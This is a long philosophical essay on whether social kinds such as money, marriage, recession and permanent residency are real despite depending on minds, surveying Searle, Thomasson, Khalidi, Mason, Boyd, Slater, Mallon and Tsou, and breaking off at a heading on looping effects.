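# Social kinds as real, predictive and mind-dependent categories, and whether moral categories are among them

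## What is a social kind, and what would it take for one to be real?

A social kind is a grouping of things that exists only where people stand in certain relations, hold certain attitudes or follow certain practices. Money, marriages, governments, recessions and football teams are all social kinds. Without people, there could still be metal in the ground, but there would be no money. Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what social things are and what makes them so. It overlaps heavily with economics, sociology and law.

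Courts sometimes have to answer such questions. In 1992 the High Court of Australia decided *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, a case brought by Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people over land on Mer Island. Queensland argued that native title to the land had never existed. The judges considered the islanders' villages, permanent buildings and long-standing customs about who was to live where, and ruled that native title was possible. Brian Epstein's *Social Ontology* uses the case to show how much depends on an account of what property is. The court needed conditions for a piece of land to belong to someone, and it is debatable whose law should supply them.

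Philosophers disagree about exactly where the social begins. Many late nineteenth-century writers took the crowd as their standard example, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert hesitates to call crowds social at all, because many of them lack shared norms and commitments. These borderline cases matter less here than the doubt about whether even clear cases of social kinds are real. On a prominent view, social kinds depend on minds, and Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, notes that people often conclude from this that they are not real. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what "real" and "depend" mean.

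### Categories, kinds and prediction

A category is a concept that people use to classify things, and a kind is the grouping in the world that the concept may or may not pick out. The philosopher of science Muhammad Ali Khalidi makes this distinction in *Natural Kinds*, where he treats categories as part of language and theory. Either can exist without the other. Chemists once had the category *phlogiston*, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, but there was no such substance. Lithium-7 existed for billions of years before anyone had a category for it.

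Evidence that a category corresponds to a kind has to be indirect, because nobody can compare the two directly. Most of it comes from what the category allows people to infer. A category is projectible when what is found in some of its members can reasonably be expected in others. Khalidi, who takes the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, defines it more exactly as a relation between two categories: P is projectible relative to Q if and only if there is a legitimate inductive inference from "x is P" to "x is Q".

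Lithium-7 is one of the clearest examples of a real kind. The definition requires only that an atom have three protons and four neutrons. Khalidi (2015) points out in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* that many other properties follow causally from this composition, including a characteristic density, melting point and electrical conductivity. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can therefore expect the next to have the same melting point, and can explain why.

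The things with a mass of exactly one kilogram form a category with perfectly sharp boundaries, sharper than those of most categories in biology. Khalidi's examples are his laptop and a pineapple he bought last week, which both really have that mass. But someone who learns that an unseen object has a mass of one kilogram can infer almost nothing else about it, apart from trivialities such as its having a mass of less than two kilograms. Khalidi thinks *massive object* may well pick out a kind, since everything with mass also exerts a gravitational pull on everything else with mass, but the particular value of one kilogram isn't associated with other properties in this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example, the category of round and green things, which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls.

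A category's projectibility is evidence that it picks out a real kind. A real kind, in the sense this subject needs, is a grouping whose members share properties for a reason, so that it supports explanation and prediction. The members needn't share every property; a loose cluster is enough. If a category keeps yielding good predictions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing in the world held the relevant properties together. Some philosophers grant that certain categories are more useful than others but deny that the useful ones mark real divisions. They then need another explanation of why those categories are useful, and it is hard to see how one could leave out the way things in the world are connected. Still, the argument from successful prediction establishes only that there is some reason for the clustering, which need not lie in physics or chemistry.

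Most of the literature uses the term "natural kinds" for what this discussion calls real kinds. Khalidi prefers "real kinds", a phrase he finds in John Stuart Mill. "Natural" can contrast with "arbitrary", which is roughly what philosophers intend, but it can also contrast with "artificial" or "social". A reader who takes it to mean "not social" will think that money isn't a natural kind before anyone has offered an argument.

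### Four examples

Four social kinds will come up again and again, and they differ in useful ways.

Money is the most common example of a social kind in the literature. A banknote works as money because people accept it, and what it is made from hardly matters. There are limits, though, and Khalidi observes that money made of ice would not work well in a warm country.

Marriage is a matter of convention: societies decide who may marry, how, and what follows. Yet knowing whether someone is married can be quite informative. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on natural kinds, unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and how often they go to prison. No marriage law mentions any of these things. So a category can rest on convention and still be projectible. Real categories are better contrasted with categories like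 *round and green*, whose members have nothing in common beyond meeting the criteria for membership, than with conventional ones.

A recession is different again, because nobody has to think about recessions for one to occur. It consists of falling trade and demand, rising unemployment and the like. Khalidi quotes the philosopher Amie Thomasson, who holds that an economic state can be a recession "even if no one thinks it is". People in such an economy would need beliefs and desires about prices, wages and jobs, but not the concept of a recession.

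The category of permanent resident lies at the other extreme. The status exists in a country because officials have laid down conditions for it, and a person has it because officials have judged that she meets them. If an official wrongly believes that an applicant has a criminal record, that belief usually settles her status. In a country whose law demands a clean record, a sociologist who reports that newly admitted permanent residents have no criminal records has only found what legislators required. But she can still discover facts that the law doesn't require, such as that most permanent residents live in cities. Khalidi cites a suggestive figure from Canada, where virtually all of the roughly 1.8 million immigrants who arrived during the 1990s settled in one of the country's 27 census metropolitan areas.

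One way the examples differ is in how far a kind's existence depends on people having it in mind, and Khalidi sorts social kinds into three types on that basis.

### Searle's puzzle

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the American philosopher John Searle (1995) asks how there can be hard facts about "things that exist only because we believe them to exist", such as money, property, governments and marriages. It is a fact that Searle's younger sister got married on a certain 14 December, and that the piece of paper in his pocket is a five-dollar bill. Anyone who denied either would be wrong, whatever their tastes or moral opinions. Yet the paper is money only because people take it to be money.

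Searle shows how strange social facts are with a scene in a Paris café. A man orders a beer in broken French, drinks it, leaves some money on the table and goes. A complete physical and chemical description of the scene would leave out most of what happened, because those facts do not depend on molecules alone. It would not mention that the restaurant, rather than the waiter, owned the beer, or that the customer had to pay the listed price whether or not he had seen the list.

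Searle's answer is that "subjective" and "objective" each have two senses, and that the puzzle comes from running them together.

In the epistemic sense, "objective" and "subjective" describe judgments. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is epistemically objective because the facts make it true or false regardless of how anyone feels about it. "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is epistemically subjective because its truth depends on the attitudes and points of view of those who make and hear it. Searle allows that the distinction is a matter of degree.

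In the ontological sense, "objective" and "subjective" describe how things exist. A mountain is ontologically objective because it exists whether or not anyone perceives or thinks about it, while a pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only when someone feels it.

The two distinctions are independent. Calling Mount Everest more beautiful than Mount Whitney is an epistemically subjective judgment about two ontologically objective things. Reporting a pain in one's lower back states an epistemically objective fact about something ontologically subjective, since the pain is really there and a person who faked it would be saying something false. On Searle's view, money is ontologically subjective too, because it exists only because of people's attitudes, yet there is a fact of the matter about whether this piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill. *Social Ontology* (Searle 2006) adds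 that the social sciences would be impossible if there could be no epistemically objective facts about ontologically subjective things.

Searle also offers a rough test, on which a feature of the world is what he calls observer-relative if it could not have existed without conscious beings. Citizenship is observer-relative by this test, and gravity is not. The test needs one correction, because the attitudes that make paper into money also depend on conscious beings but are not themselves observer-relative. If I think a note is worth twenty dollars, I think so regardless of what other people believe about my attitude. So in Searle's picture, social facts about things like money and marriage rest on ordinary psychological facts.

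### Two ways of depending on minds

"Mind-dependent" covers two different relations. A thing depends causally on minds when mental states helped to bring it about. The polyethylene in plastic bags depends on minds in this way because people decided to manufacture it, and so do dog breeds, because people chose which dogs to mate. Once these things exist, though, no one's thoughts are part of what they are. Plastic bags would still be polyethylene if every mind disappeared.

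A thing depends constitutively on minds when mental states are part of what it is to be that thing. Money seems to be like this. Khalidi imagines a community that suddenly stops accepting money and takes up barter. The notes and coins might still exist, but there would be no money. Emotions more obviously depend on minds constitutively, because an emotion is a mental state. Recessions arguably do too, even if no one has heard of them, because an economy consists of buying, selling and hiring, which people do with beliefs and purposes.

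One object can have both mind-independent and mind-dependent properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1000. Everyone could be wrong about the diamond being made of carbon, but if everyone came to think it was worth more, it would be worth more.

Anyone who argues that something is unreal because it is mind-dependent therefore has to say, as Mason insists, which relation to our mental states is supposed to make it unreal.

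### Moral realism in two strengths

Moral philosophers use "realism" for at least two views, and the weaker is easily mistaken for the stronger. The weaker view, minimal moral realism, is that moral claims can be true or false and that some of them are true. On this view, "Nigel ought to keep his promise" purports to state a fact, just as "Nyx is a black cat" does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), from which the example comes, moral realists more or less agree on this much, and it carries no particular commitment about what makes moral claims true.

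Mind-independent moral realism adds that the basic moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes or practices. The claim is limited to basic truths because hardly anyone denies that the wrongness of a particular act can depend on minds in some way, for instance on what the agent intended or how much pain the victim felt. According to this view, neither people's disapproval of cruelty nor a community's practice of condemning it is what ultimately makes cruelty wrong.

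A person could accept the first view, reject the second, and think that moral claims are true in something like the way claims about banknotes are. Some philosophers would call this a kind of realism, and others would say that it changes the subject.

Moral categories appear to support some predictions. Realists such as Nicholas Sturgeon have argued that kindness and considerateness promote cooperation, so people who lack both are much less likely to enjoy the cooperation of others. Critics such as Gilbert Harman have replied that moral facts explain nothing, since our upbringing and culture would have led us to the same moral beliefs whether or not there were any such facts. Even if Sturgeon is right, and a person or a language model trained on human writing can use a moral category to predict how people will behave, that doesn't settle what kind of thing the category picks out. Lithium-7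 and marriage both support predictions, but only marriage depends on minds to exist.

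## Does depending on minds make a kind unreal?

Many philosophers think money's dependence on minds makes it less than fully real. Their best argument is that people can be thoroughly wrong about lithium, but it is hard to see how a whole society could be thoroughly wrong about what its own money is.

### What a community cannot get wrong

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, gives this argument its most exact form. She starts from what realists usually say about kinds such as gold. Gold could exist in a world with no mental states (the Independence Principle), and its boundaries don't depend on what anyone believes about them. Two more principles follow from this second point. Everyone might be ignorant of the conditions that make something gold (the Ignorance Principle), and any beliefs people hold about the nature of gold could be badly wrong (the Error Principle), as people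 were wrong about whales when they treated them as fish.

Thomasson argues that all three principles fail for institutional kinds, such as money and presidents. She takes over Searle's idea that a community creates such kinds by accepting rules about what counts as what, and turns it into a condition:

Necessarily, something is a K if and only if it meets some set of conditions that the community accepts as sufficient for being a K.

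Suppose Americans collectively accept that any bill issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing is money. They can't be wrong about this in the way people were wrong about whales, because their accepting the condition is what makes it sufficient. So the Error Principle fails. The Ignorance Principle fails too, because if there is any money at all, the community must already accept some condition for being money, and must be right about it. Thomasson means this as a logical claim, not a causal one, because she thinks the very idea of money presupposes agreement about what counts as money.

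The argument also affects how words refer. On a causal theory of reference, someone can point at a sample of gold and apply the word "gold" to whatever is of the same kind, and the nature of the sample then determines what else the word covers. A community's own word for money can't have started this way, because there was no such kind to point at until people accepted some conditions for being money. A foreigner, however, can point at a pile of dollar bills and coin a word for whatever has the same institutional features, even if she is completely wrong about what those features are.

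This privilege covers only the conditions that a community accepts as sufficient, not other beliefs about the kind. Searle mentions the belief that something is money only if gold backs it, which can be false because it is about what money requires. A community may also think that God appointed its king and not notice that his position depends on its own acceptance. Thomasson excludes kinds such as recession and racism from the privilege, since they can exist without anyone accepting anything about them.

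Still, money differs from gold. A researcher could overturn everything anyone has ever thought about what gold is. She couldn't do this for her own society's money, because what counts as money there is partly the society's decision. If real kinds are only those that can be discovered whatever people think about them, money isn't a real kind.

Chakravartty, in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, offers a definition with the same result. A realist about a kind holds that it exists whether or not anyone thinks it does. Money doesn't meet this definition, because nothing is money unless people conceive of it as money. Most mental properties can meet it, because although they need minds to exist, they don't depend on what anyone thinks about them. Some social kinds can meet it too. Chakravartty goes on to argue that realism about kinds is untenable in general, so money is not the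 only kind for which he rejects it.

### Khalidi's two questions

Khalidi agrees that some social kinds depend on people's thoughts about them, but he thinks Searle treated too many kinds as if they worked the same way. He asks whether a kind can exist without attitudes towards the kind itself, and whether its instances can exist without attitudes towards them. An "attitude" here is any thought that represents the thing, whether or not the thinker approves of it.

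| Examples | Must people have thoughts about the kind? | Must people regard each instance as one? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes |

Racism requires some people to look down on others because of the group they belong to, but it doesn't require anyone to have the concept of racism. Racists may deny that they are prejudiced, and their victims may have no word for what is happening to them. Historians then have to explain how such a kind emerged before anyone recognised it, a problem that *Kinds Before Their Concepts* (2026) takes up for race.

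Money is different, because it needs rules about currency, and whoever introduced those rules must have had money in mind. But a particular bill can be money without anyone thinking about it. In Searle's example, a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press straight into a crack in the floorboards is still a ten-dollar bill.

Khalidi puts war in the same group as money. He disagrees with Searle, who thinks an event is a war only if people think it is one. Searle imagines a huge cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that its casualty rate exceeds that of the Battle of Austerlitz. Searle says it is still only an amazing cocktail party. Khalidi replies that a judge or a sociologist could correctly conclude that it was a brawl, even if every guest went on calling it a party. Likewise, a border skirmish could drag on and escalate into a war even if neither country declared one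 and nobody at the time thought of it as one. Historians would judge by how many troops fought, how many died and how long it lasted.

Nobody becomes prime minister by accident in this way. Pericles dominated Athenian politics for decades, but calling him the prime minister of Athens is a figure of speech, because Athens had no such office and nobody regarded him as holding it.

These cases put some pressure on Thomasson, though less than it might seem. She can allow that people misjudge particular conflicts, but not that a community accepts some condition as sufficient for war and is wrong about it. Khalidi comes close to describing such a case, in which a country declares war and diplomats settle the matter before anyone fires a shot. He thinks it may be perverse to call that a war. Thomasson could plausibly reply that nobody ever accepted a bare declaration as enough, but then she has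 to say which conditions people do accept, and for war it is hard to write them down.

### Unicorns, pains and tigers

Some realists make independence from minds a test of reality because they want to exclude things that exist only in someone's imagination, such as unicorns and wizardry. Khalidi thinks this is a good motive, but objects that the test also excludes a great deal that is plainly real. It would rule out the element roentgenium, which scientists synthesised in a laboratory, the cereal triticale, which breeders produced, and horses, which selective breeding shaped. It would also rule out mental states such as depression, which isn't imaginary in the way unicorns are.

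One repair is to say that only constitutive dependence on minds makes a kind unreal. Roentgenium could then still be real, since it depends on minds only causally. Khalidi objects that nobody has said clearly what constitution is. The philosopher Richard Boyd denies that scientists' adopting a theory makes any "further sort of contribution" to the causal powers of what they study, beyond its ordinary causal effects. Khalidi finds no clear account of what that further contribution would be. The repair also seems to rule out too much. If minds constitute unicorns, they also constitute beliefs, desires and pains, which would then be no more real than unicorns.

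The other repair is to say that only kinds that *necessarily* depend on minds are unreal. Polyethylene and horses could have come into existence in a mindless world, whereas unicorns and wizardry, as figments, could not. But pains and wars also necessarily depend on minds, so this repair still counts them as unreal.

Khalidi concludes that mind-dependence is irrelevant to whether a kind is real. Tigers, larvae and metabolism wouldn't exist without life, and nobody thinks that makes them unreal. Mind, like life, is a natural phenomenon found in certain complex systems, and he sees no reason why depending on it should make a kind unreal either. In *Cognitive Ontology* (2023), he later defended realism about the kinds of cognitive science against a similar worry.

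He also doubts that there can be objective facts about money if, as Searle says, money is ontologically subjective. Sherlock Holmes plausibly exists only subjectively, and it is not an objective fact about the world that he lived at 221B Baker Street. But Searle can fairly reply that he models money on pain, not fiction.

Khalidi's counterexamples refute a criterion that excludes everything in which minds play a part, but not Chakravartty's narrower one. Roentgenium, horses and pains can all exist without anyone thinking that they do, and money can't. The comparison with life doesn't remove this difference. Tigers depend on life for their existence, but no living thing determines what counts as a tiger, whereas people do determine what counts as money if Thomasson is right. An anti-realist can therefore drop the broad criterion and keep the narrow one, but she then needs a reason to think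 that this narrower dependence makes money less real than gold, and not merely different from it.

### Mason's two tasks

Mason sets two tasks for anti-realists who argue that social kinds are unreal because they depend on minds. They must identify a relation by which social kinds depend on our mental states (the Dependence Task), then show that standing in that relation makes social kinds unreal (the Anti-Realist Task). Mason argues that every existing proposal fails at one task or the other.

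Anti-realists seldom explain what they mean by "unreal", and rely mostly on metaphors about what is "out there" and what our minds "project" onto it. They don't deny that money exists or that statements about it can be true. They agree that dollar bills are money and that blue gym socks aren't. They also can't mean that money is missing from the most fundamental level of reality, because water is missing from it too, and they count water as real.

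Mason first considers Thomasson's principle in the form that nothing is money unless people accept certain conditions for being money. She replies that two things can always go together without one depending on the other. If numbers exist necessarily, then marriage exists only if the number two exists, but nobody thinks that marriage depends on the number two.

An anti-realist could make the stronger claim that people's acceptance *grounds* the fact that a bill is money, meaning that it non-causally makes the bill money. Mason is willing to grant this for the sake of argument, but she doesn't see how it makes money unreal. If I know that Sacramento is the capital of California, I know it partly in virtue of believing it, but that is no reason to call my knowledge unreal.

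Mason says much the same about statuses that people confer on one another, such as permanent residency. She takes the idea of conferred statuses from the philosopher Ásta. If such a status consists in how people respond to its holder, it resembles colour, on the view that to be red is to be disposed to produce reddish sensations in us. Mason thinks such a disposition is as real as a disposition to shatter.

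Mason rejects the proposal that people decide the nature of money, though it best captures the anti-realist's intuition. In her view, money is by nature a common medium of exchange and a measure and store of value. If people started using the word "money" for a kind whose essential feature was being yellow, they would be applying the word to something else, not changing what money is. Convention does determine whether any money exists, and whether banknotes or cowry shells serve as money.

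This is a good reply to Thomasson because it shows where the privilege she describes applies. Americans perhaps can't be wrong about whether their bills count as money among them, but economists still have plenty to find out about media of exchange. The reply gives realists little support, though, because Mason's argument applies to every kind. Nobody could change the nature of *thing with a mass of exactly one kilogram* either, and that grouping is nearly useless for prediction. Mason says that she has only removed a reason for thinking social kinds unreal, and has not shown that they are real.

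### Classifications that evidence could overturn

In *Natural Kinds, Mind Independence, and Defeasibility*, Ereshefsky proposes replacing the condition of mind-independence with one of defeasibility. A classification asserts links between properties. The category *gold*, for instance, links having atomic number 79 with conducting electricity. Ereshefsky calls a classification defeasible if evidence could show such a link to be false, whether or not such evidence ever turns up. He thinks scientists need their categories to be defeasible because they use them to investigate the world.

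Sociologists who use the category *Black American* link racist beliefs to where people go to school, how much they earn and how long they live. The category depends on what people think, but it passes because the sociologists could be wrong about the effects of those thoughts. A link set by law, such as a rule that permanent residents must be able to swim, fails because no survey could refute it. For Khalidi, the problem is that law rather than causation connects permanent residency to being able to swim.

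Most institutional kinds mix the two sorts of link. The Bank of Canada decides that a certain type of plastic note is a hundred-dollar bill, so there is nothing to test. But someone who thinks the Canadian government accepts these bills as payment for taxes could be wrong. Ereshefsky therefore requires only that some of the links be defeasible. Under this requirement, permanent residents qualify again as soon as someone studies, say, their household incomes.

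After this amendment the requirement excludes very little. Even phlogiston meets it, because chemists could, and did, refute claims about it. Ereshefsky accepts this and presents defeasibility as a necessary condition. He would also require that the classification be well tested and undefeated. He says that defeasibility is a condition on which classifications to accept, and he does not address the metaphysics. An anti-realist could agree with all of this. But it does weaken her appeal to discovery, because people can be infallible about the rule that defines a kind and still be wrong about nearly everything else about it.

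### Vague boundaries

Many social kinds have no sharp boundaries. Economists argue about whether a particular downturn is a recession and whether cryptocurrency is money. Philosophers have cited this vagueness both for and against the view that social kinds are real.

Franda, in *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries*, uses it against realism. He accepts that social kinds exist but disputes the claim that some of them have natural boundaries, meaning boundaries that hold whatever people think. He suspects that this claim rests on a confusion. When Thomasson says that there could be a recession without anyone having the concept, she is talking about an event. It doesn't follow that the grouping of such events into a kind would exist without us.

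Franda then presents the realist with a dilemma. If the boundary of *recession* is independent of our concepts and also vague, then the world itself contains vagueness, and it is highly controversial whether it can. If the real boundary is sharp, then the vague categories that economists use don't match it, and social scientists have yet to find the kinds they hoped to study. The anti-realist can avoid both problems by attributing the vagueness to our concepts. Franda adds that some concepts are still better than others, since the category of recession would explain nothing if economists counted every two-week fall in GDP as one.

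The distinction between events and groupings is fair, but a realist can reply that downturns may resemble one another for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's concept of a recession. That may be all she means by calling recession a real kind. Franda says the dilemma applies to biological kinds as well. If so, it is as much a problem for tigers as for recessions, and dependence on minds isn't what causes it.

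*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) argues that vagueness is a bigger problem for anti-realists. If people's collective attitudes fix the conditions for belonging to a kind, those people should know infallibly what belongs to it and never come across a borderline case. But experts often do. For example, the Bank of England leaves shares in money market funds out of its statistics on the money supply, while the European Central Bank includes them. The paper attributes the difference to the Bank of England using an institutional definition of money and the European Central Bank a functional one. The choice has practical consequences because central banks rely on these measurements to set monetary policy.

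Experts disagree in this case, so an anti-realist can't easily answer that only experts fix the conditions. Limiting her claim to legal kinds may not help, because these can be vague even though legislators write down the conditions. Franda thinks legal kinds have sharp boundaries, but the 2026 paper cites a British act of 1994 that made noise an offence once it was loud enough to cause "serious distress", and nobody can say exactly how loud that is. Realists, by contrast, can expect borderline cases. If money is a cluster of properties that markets and regulators tend to keep together, some assets will have more of those properties than others.

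This argument attributes a stronger claim to Thomasson than she makes. She holds that a community can't be wrong in accepting a condition as sufficient, but it doesn't follow that the community knows which things meet that condition. Legislators can make noise that causes serious distress an offence without knowing whether a particular party caused such distress. Similarly, accepting that banknotes are money doesn't settle the status of fund shares. Johan Brännmark's *Three sources of social indeterminacy* explains the vagueness more naturally. If people's ideas help to make institutions, and those ideas are disorganised, then the institutions will probably be messy too.

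The example of the two central banks does not clearly support either side. The banks may have adopted different statistical conventions for their own purposes, in which case there is no single boundary that either could get wrong. Or they may be drawing different boundaries around one real cluster of assets. Deciding between these would require checking whether the assets they count as money behave alike in ways that neither bank wrote into its definition.

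## What makes a social category support prediction?

If banknotes, bank deposits and fund shares behave alike in ways that no central bank wrote into its definition, something must be keeping their shared properties together. Theories of kinds disagree about what that has to be. The best-known theory is in Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), which takes biological species as its model and extends the idea to social kinds.

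### Property clusters

Boyd thinks many kinds have no single defining property. Their members share most of a set of properties, and causes keep those properties together, roughly as a body keeps its temperature steady. He calls such a kind a homeostatic property cluster. A recession illustrates the parts of this definition.

A social category supports prediction only if its properties cluster and the clustering is contingent. In a recession, for example, demand falls, trade shrinks and unemployment rises. These things often happen together, but unemployment could rise while trade was growing. If rising unemployment were part of what "shrinking trade" meant, nobody could learn anything by finding the two together.

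The properties must also cluster for a reason. Tsou's *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories* gives Boyd's later version of this condition, which is that some of the properties make others more likely, or underlying mechanisms maintain them, or both. A recession can involve both. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so firms sell less and lay off more workers, while a banking crisis may be reducing jobs, spending and sales at the same time.

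The cluster must also have effects that matter for explanation or prediction. A government that knows its economy is in recession can expect to collect less tax and pay out more in benefits. It couldn't infer this from a fall in orders at one firm.

Boyd accepts that when some of the properties are missing, or a mechanism has stopped working, there may be no fact about whether a thing belongs to the kind. He argues that making the boundary precise would make the category worse. When one species splits into two, there have to be populations in between, and a biologist who drew a sharp line through them would hide how species form.

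On this view, researchers who want to use a kind for explanation or prediction have to discover which properties and mechanisms define it, rather than stipulate them. Boyd contrasts *gene*, whose definition should contain little convention, with *fish fork*, whose definition can be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State involves both consent, a psychological notion that figures in many explanations, and conventional matters such as whether a member of the clergy was properly ordained. Consent will probably be more useful than ordination to a demographer trying to explain why married men live longer.

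### Does there have to be a mechanism?

Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but drops the mechanism and the homeostasis. Gold's density and melting point occur together because both follow from the make-up of its atoms, not because anything regulates them. Khalidi calls gold's atomic number and mass number its core properties, and calls the properties they cause derivative. Conditions such as air pressure usually also affect the derivative properties, which can in turn cause further ones. In a diagram with properties as points and causal links as arrows, the core of a real kind would usually be a point, or a small group of points, with many arrows leading from it.

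This picture also explains why we can infer one property from another that doesn't cause it. A person who recognises gold by its colour, lustre and softness can infer its melting point because the same atomic structure causes all four.

Categories support prediction to different degrees and in different ways. Gold has many derivative properties. Electrons have few properties beyond their charge, mass and spin, but these go together without exception. Tigers usually hunt, though many changes in an ecosystem could stop them. *Dirt* supports prediction poorly in all these ways, since sand, oil and soot have little in common except being unwanted where they are.

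Khalidi gives *refugee* as an example of a causal social category. Refugees flee hardship or persecution, then typically go through a period of adjustment and often face discrimination in the society they arrive in. Legal definitions of a refugee don't require that discrimination.

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, requires even less than Khalidi does. A thermostat is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep a room comfortable if its wiring is faulty. Having a mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee stability. There can also be stability without a stabilising mechanism. For example, natural selection sometimes favours the individuals at both extremes of a trait and gradually splits a species. A doctor or a conservationist can still make good predictions about that species, because it won't split on any timescale that matters to them.

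What Slater requires instead is that finding some of the properties be a reliable sign of the rest. He compares them to a clique of five friends. If three of them are at the mall, the other two probably are as well, even if none of them stays long. In symbols, let K be the whole cluster, and let K₁, K₂ and so on be smaller groups of its properties. The cluster is stable if, for many of these smaller groups and for every relevant supposition p,

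p □→ [(K₁x ⇒ Kx) ∧ (K₂x ⇒ Kx) ∧ …]

The arrow with a box means "if this had been so, it would still have been true that", and the double arrow means "makes it probable that". So if p had been true, anything with the properties in K₁ would still probably have had the whole cluster. The links must also hold under several such suppositions made one after another.

The relevant suppositions depend on the field. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which anthropologists believe that everyone of wholly Native American descent has blood type O or A. The small group that crossed from Siberia happened not to carry the allele for type B, and slightly different weather might have changed that. An emergency doctor can ignore this possibility because it doesn't affect how she should treat her patient. Similarly, an economist can rely on the links between orders, jobs and tax receipts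 without asking whether they would hold in a society that had never invented wages.

Whether something is a real kind therefore depends partly on a field's aims. Slater accepts this but denies that anyone can define kinds into existence. Once a field has set its standard, the world determines whether a cluster meets it.

Slater is right that people can predict from a stable pattern without knowing what causes it. But an economist who wants to know whether the pattern would survive a new tax usually has to find out what produces it, and Slater allows that researchers may need to investigate mechanisms to judge stability. So researchers who follow his account will often do the same research as those who follow Khalidi's.

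### Links made by law

A common cause can make things alike without leaving much to discover about them. Khalidi imagines a capricious billionaire whose factory produces identical widgets with no purpose. The blueprint specifies their mass, length and material, but none of these properties causes the others, and together they don't lead to anything else. If I know that something is a widget, I can infer that it weighs exactly a kilogram, but only because that is part of what it is to be a widget.

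Legislators can produce the same result with people by requiring permanent residents to be able to swim. In Khalidi's version of the example, they must be able to swim 100 metres underwater, and he thinks no sociologist would get a grant to study the connection between residency and swimming ability.

If officials used swimming ability to decide who got permanent residency, the prediction that permanent residents can swim might be the most reliable one anybody could make about them. But a survey of their swimming ability could only show how well officials had applied the rule, not what permanent residency leads to or what leads people to seek it.

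By contrast, no law requires permanent residents to live in cities. A sociologist who finds that most of them do can ask whether they move there for work or to be near relatives, and whether they would still move there if rents doubled. She might also find that their legal status has little effect on where they live. If people on temporary visas settle in cities just as often, the cause is probably something about being a recent immigrant. Permanent residency would still support the prediction, much as the colour of gold supports predictions about its melting point, but it wouldn't be the core property.

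Legal and causal links are often hard to separate. Metics, the resident foreigners of ancient Athens, traded and served in the army but could not take part in politics or own property. Khalidi thinks some of these roles were probably in place before the constitution of Cleisthenes formalised the status in 508/7 BCE. If so, the law codified an existing pattern. A law can also start a new pattern. The swimming rule would keep out many elderly applicants, so permanent residents would probably need less medical care than other people. That would be a real finding even though the rule caused it, because the rule doesn't mention medical care.

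### Social roles and how long they last

A statute defines who is a permanent resident, but many categories of people have no such statute. Mallon, in *The Construction of Human Kinds*, explains how shared ideas could hold a cluster of properties together instead. On his account, a social role exists when people have a way of picking out a category of person, attach beliefs and evaluations to it, and make many of these common knowledge, which roughly means that everyone knows them and knows that others do too. The news and scientific institutions can help spread these beliefs and evaluations.

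People then act on what they know. If employers expect members of some group to make bad managers, they won't train them to manage, and few will become good at it. Members who expect this may not apply. The expected properties begin to cluster even if they have no biological connection, and customs, institutions and habits of thought can entrench this pattern. Mallon argues that an entrenched role can produce a homeostatic property cluster of Boyd's kind. He offers this as an account of how such categories could support prediction, and leaves it to researchers to find out which of them do.

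Tsou objects that predictions of this sort are transitory. Teachers may be less likely than other people to go to prison, but the social arrangements that make this true could change. He argues that robust predictions, which hold over long periods and in very different societies, require a category that at least partly picks out a biological mechanism. One of his examples is phenylketonuria, an inherited condition. Children who have it lack a liver enzyme, so a substance found in food builds up in their blood and damages the developing brain. Because doctors understand this mechanism, they can predict that a special diet will allow an infant's brain to develop normally.

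Tsou contrasts PKU with hysteria. Recorded cases of hysteria rose dramatically in France around the 1880s. Hysteria met all of Mallon's requirements for a social role: the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot gave famous lectures on it, painters and photographers depicted it, and there were hospitals for women thought to suffer from it. But cases declined during the twentieth century and had almost disappeared by the 1980s. Psychiatrists eventually split the category into several other diagnoses.

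Hysteria shows that a well-known and well-supported role may not last, but not that it failed to last because it lacked a biological basis. Mallon would also expect the cluster to break up once doctors and the public stopped sustaining the role, so the case fits both accounts.

Housing in the United States is a better test, because segregation has outlived much of what produced it. Mallon (2020), in *Structurally-Constituted Human Kinds*, describes how formal and informal restrictions on who could buy property kept neighbourhoods segregated for more than a century after the Civil War. Explicit racial discrimination has been illegal for decades, and many measures of racism have fallen, but segregation persists in many cities. Mallon quotes the sociologists Maria Krysan and Kyle Crowder, who conclude that it "tends to perpetuate itself with no overt discrimination required". About two-thirds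 of American wealth is in real estate, and white families have seven times the wealth of black families. Wealth, schooling, employment and health may also reinforce one another, so that the cluster persists without any one of them controlling the rest. Mallon stresses that prejudice hasn't gone away, but predictions about who will be poor no longer depend on it alone.

Tsou considers a similar counterexample, the Indian caste system, and replies that generalisations about caste have lasted only because social rules and norms support them, and would fail under different rules. But predictions about PKU can fail for social reasons too. The prediction that a child with PKU would be severely disabled was usually right until doctors started prescribing the diet, which didn't change anyone's genes.

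Tsou grants that robust and transitory predictions differ only in degree, and bases the distinction on the assumption that culture evolves much faster than biology. That is probably true of people, but biology isn't always slow. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, mentions strains of bacteria in which a single cell can produce within thirty hours a population where every base pair in the genome has mutated thirty times. How robust a prediction is depends on how easily something could disrupt the particular mechanism behind it. Biological mechanisms in people are often hard to disrupt, and so are some social ones, such as a housing market that holds most families' savings.

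### Looping effects

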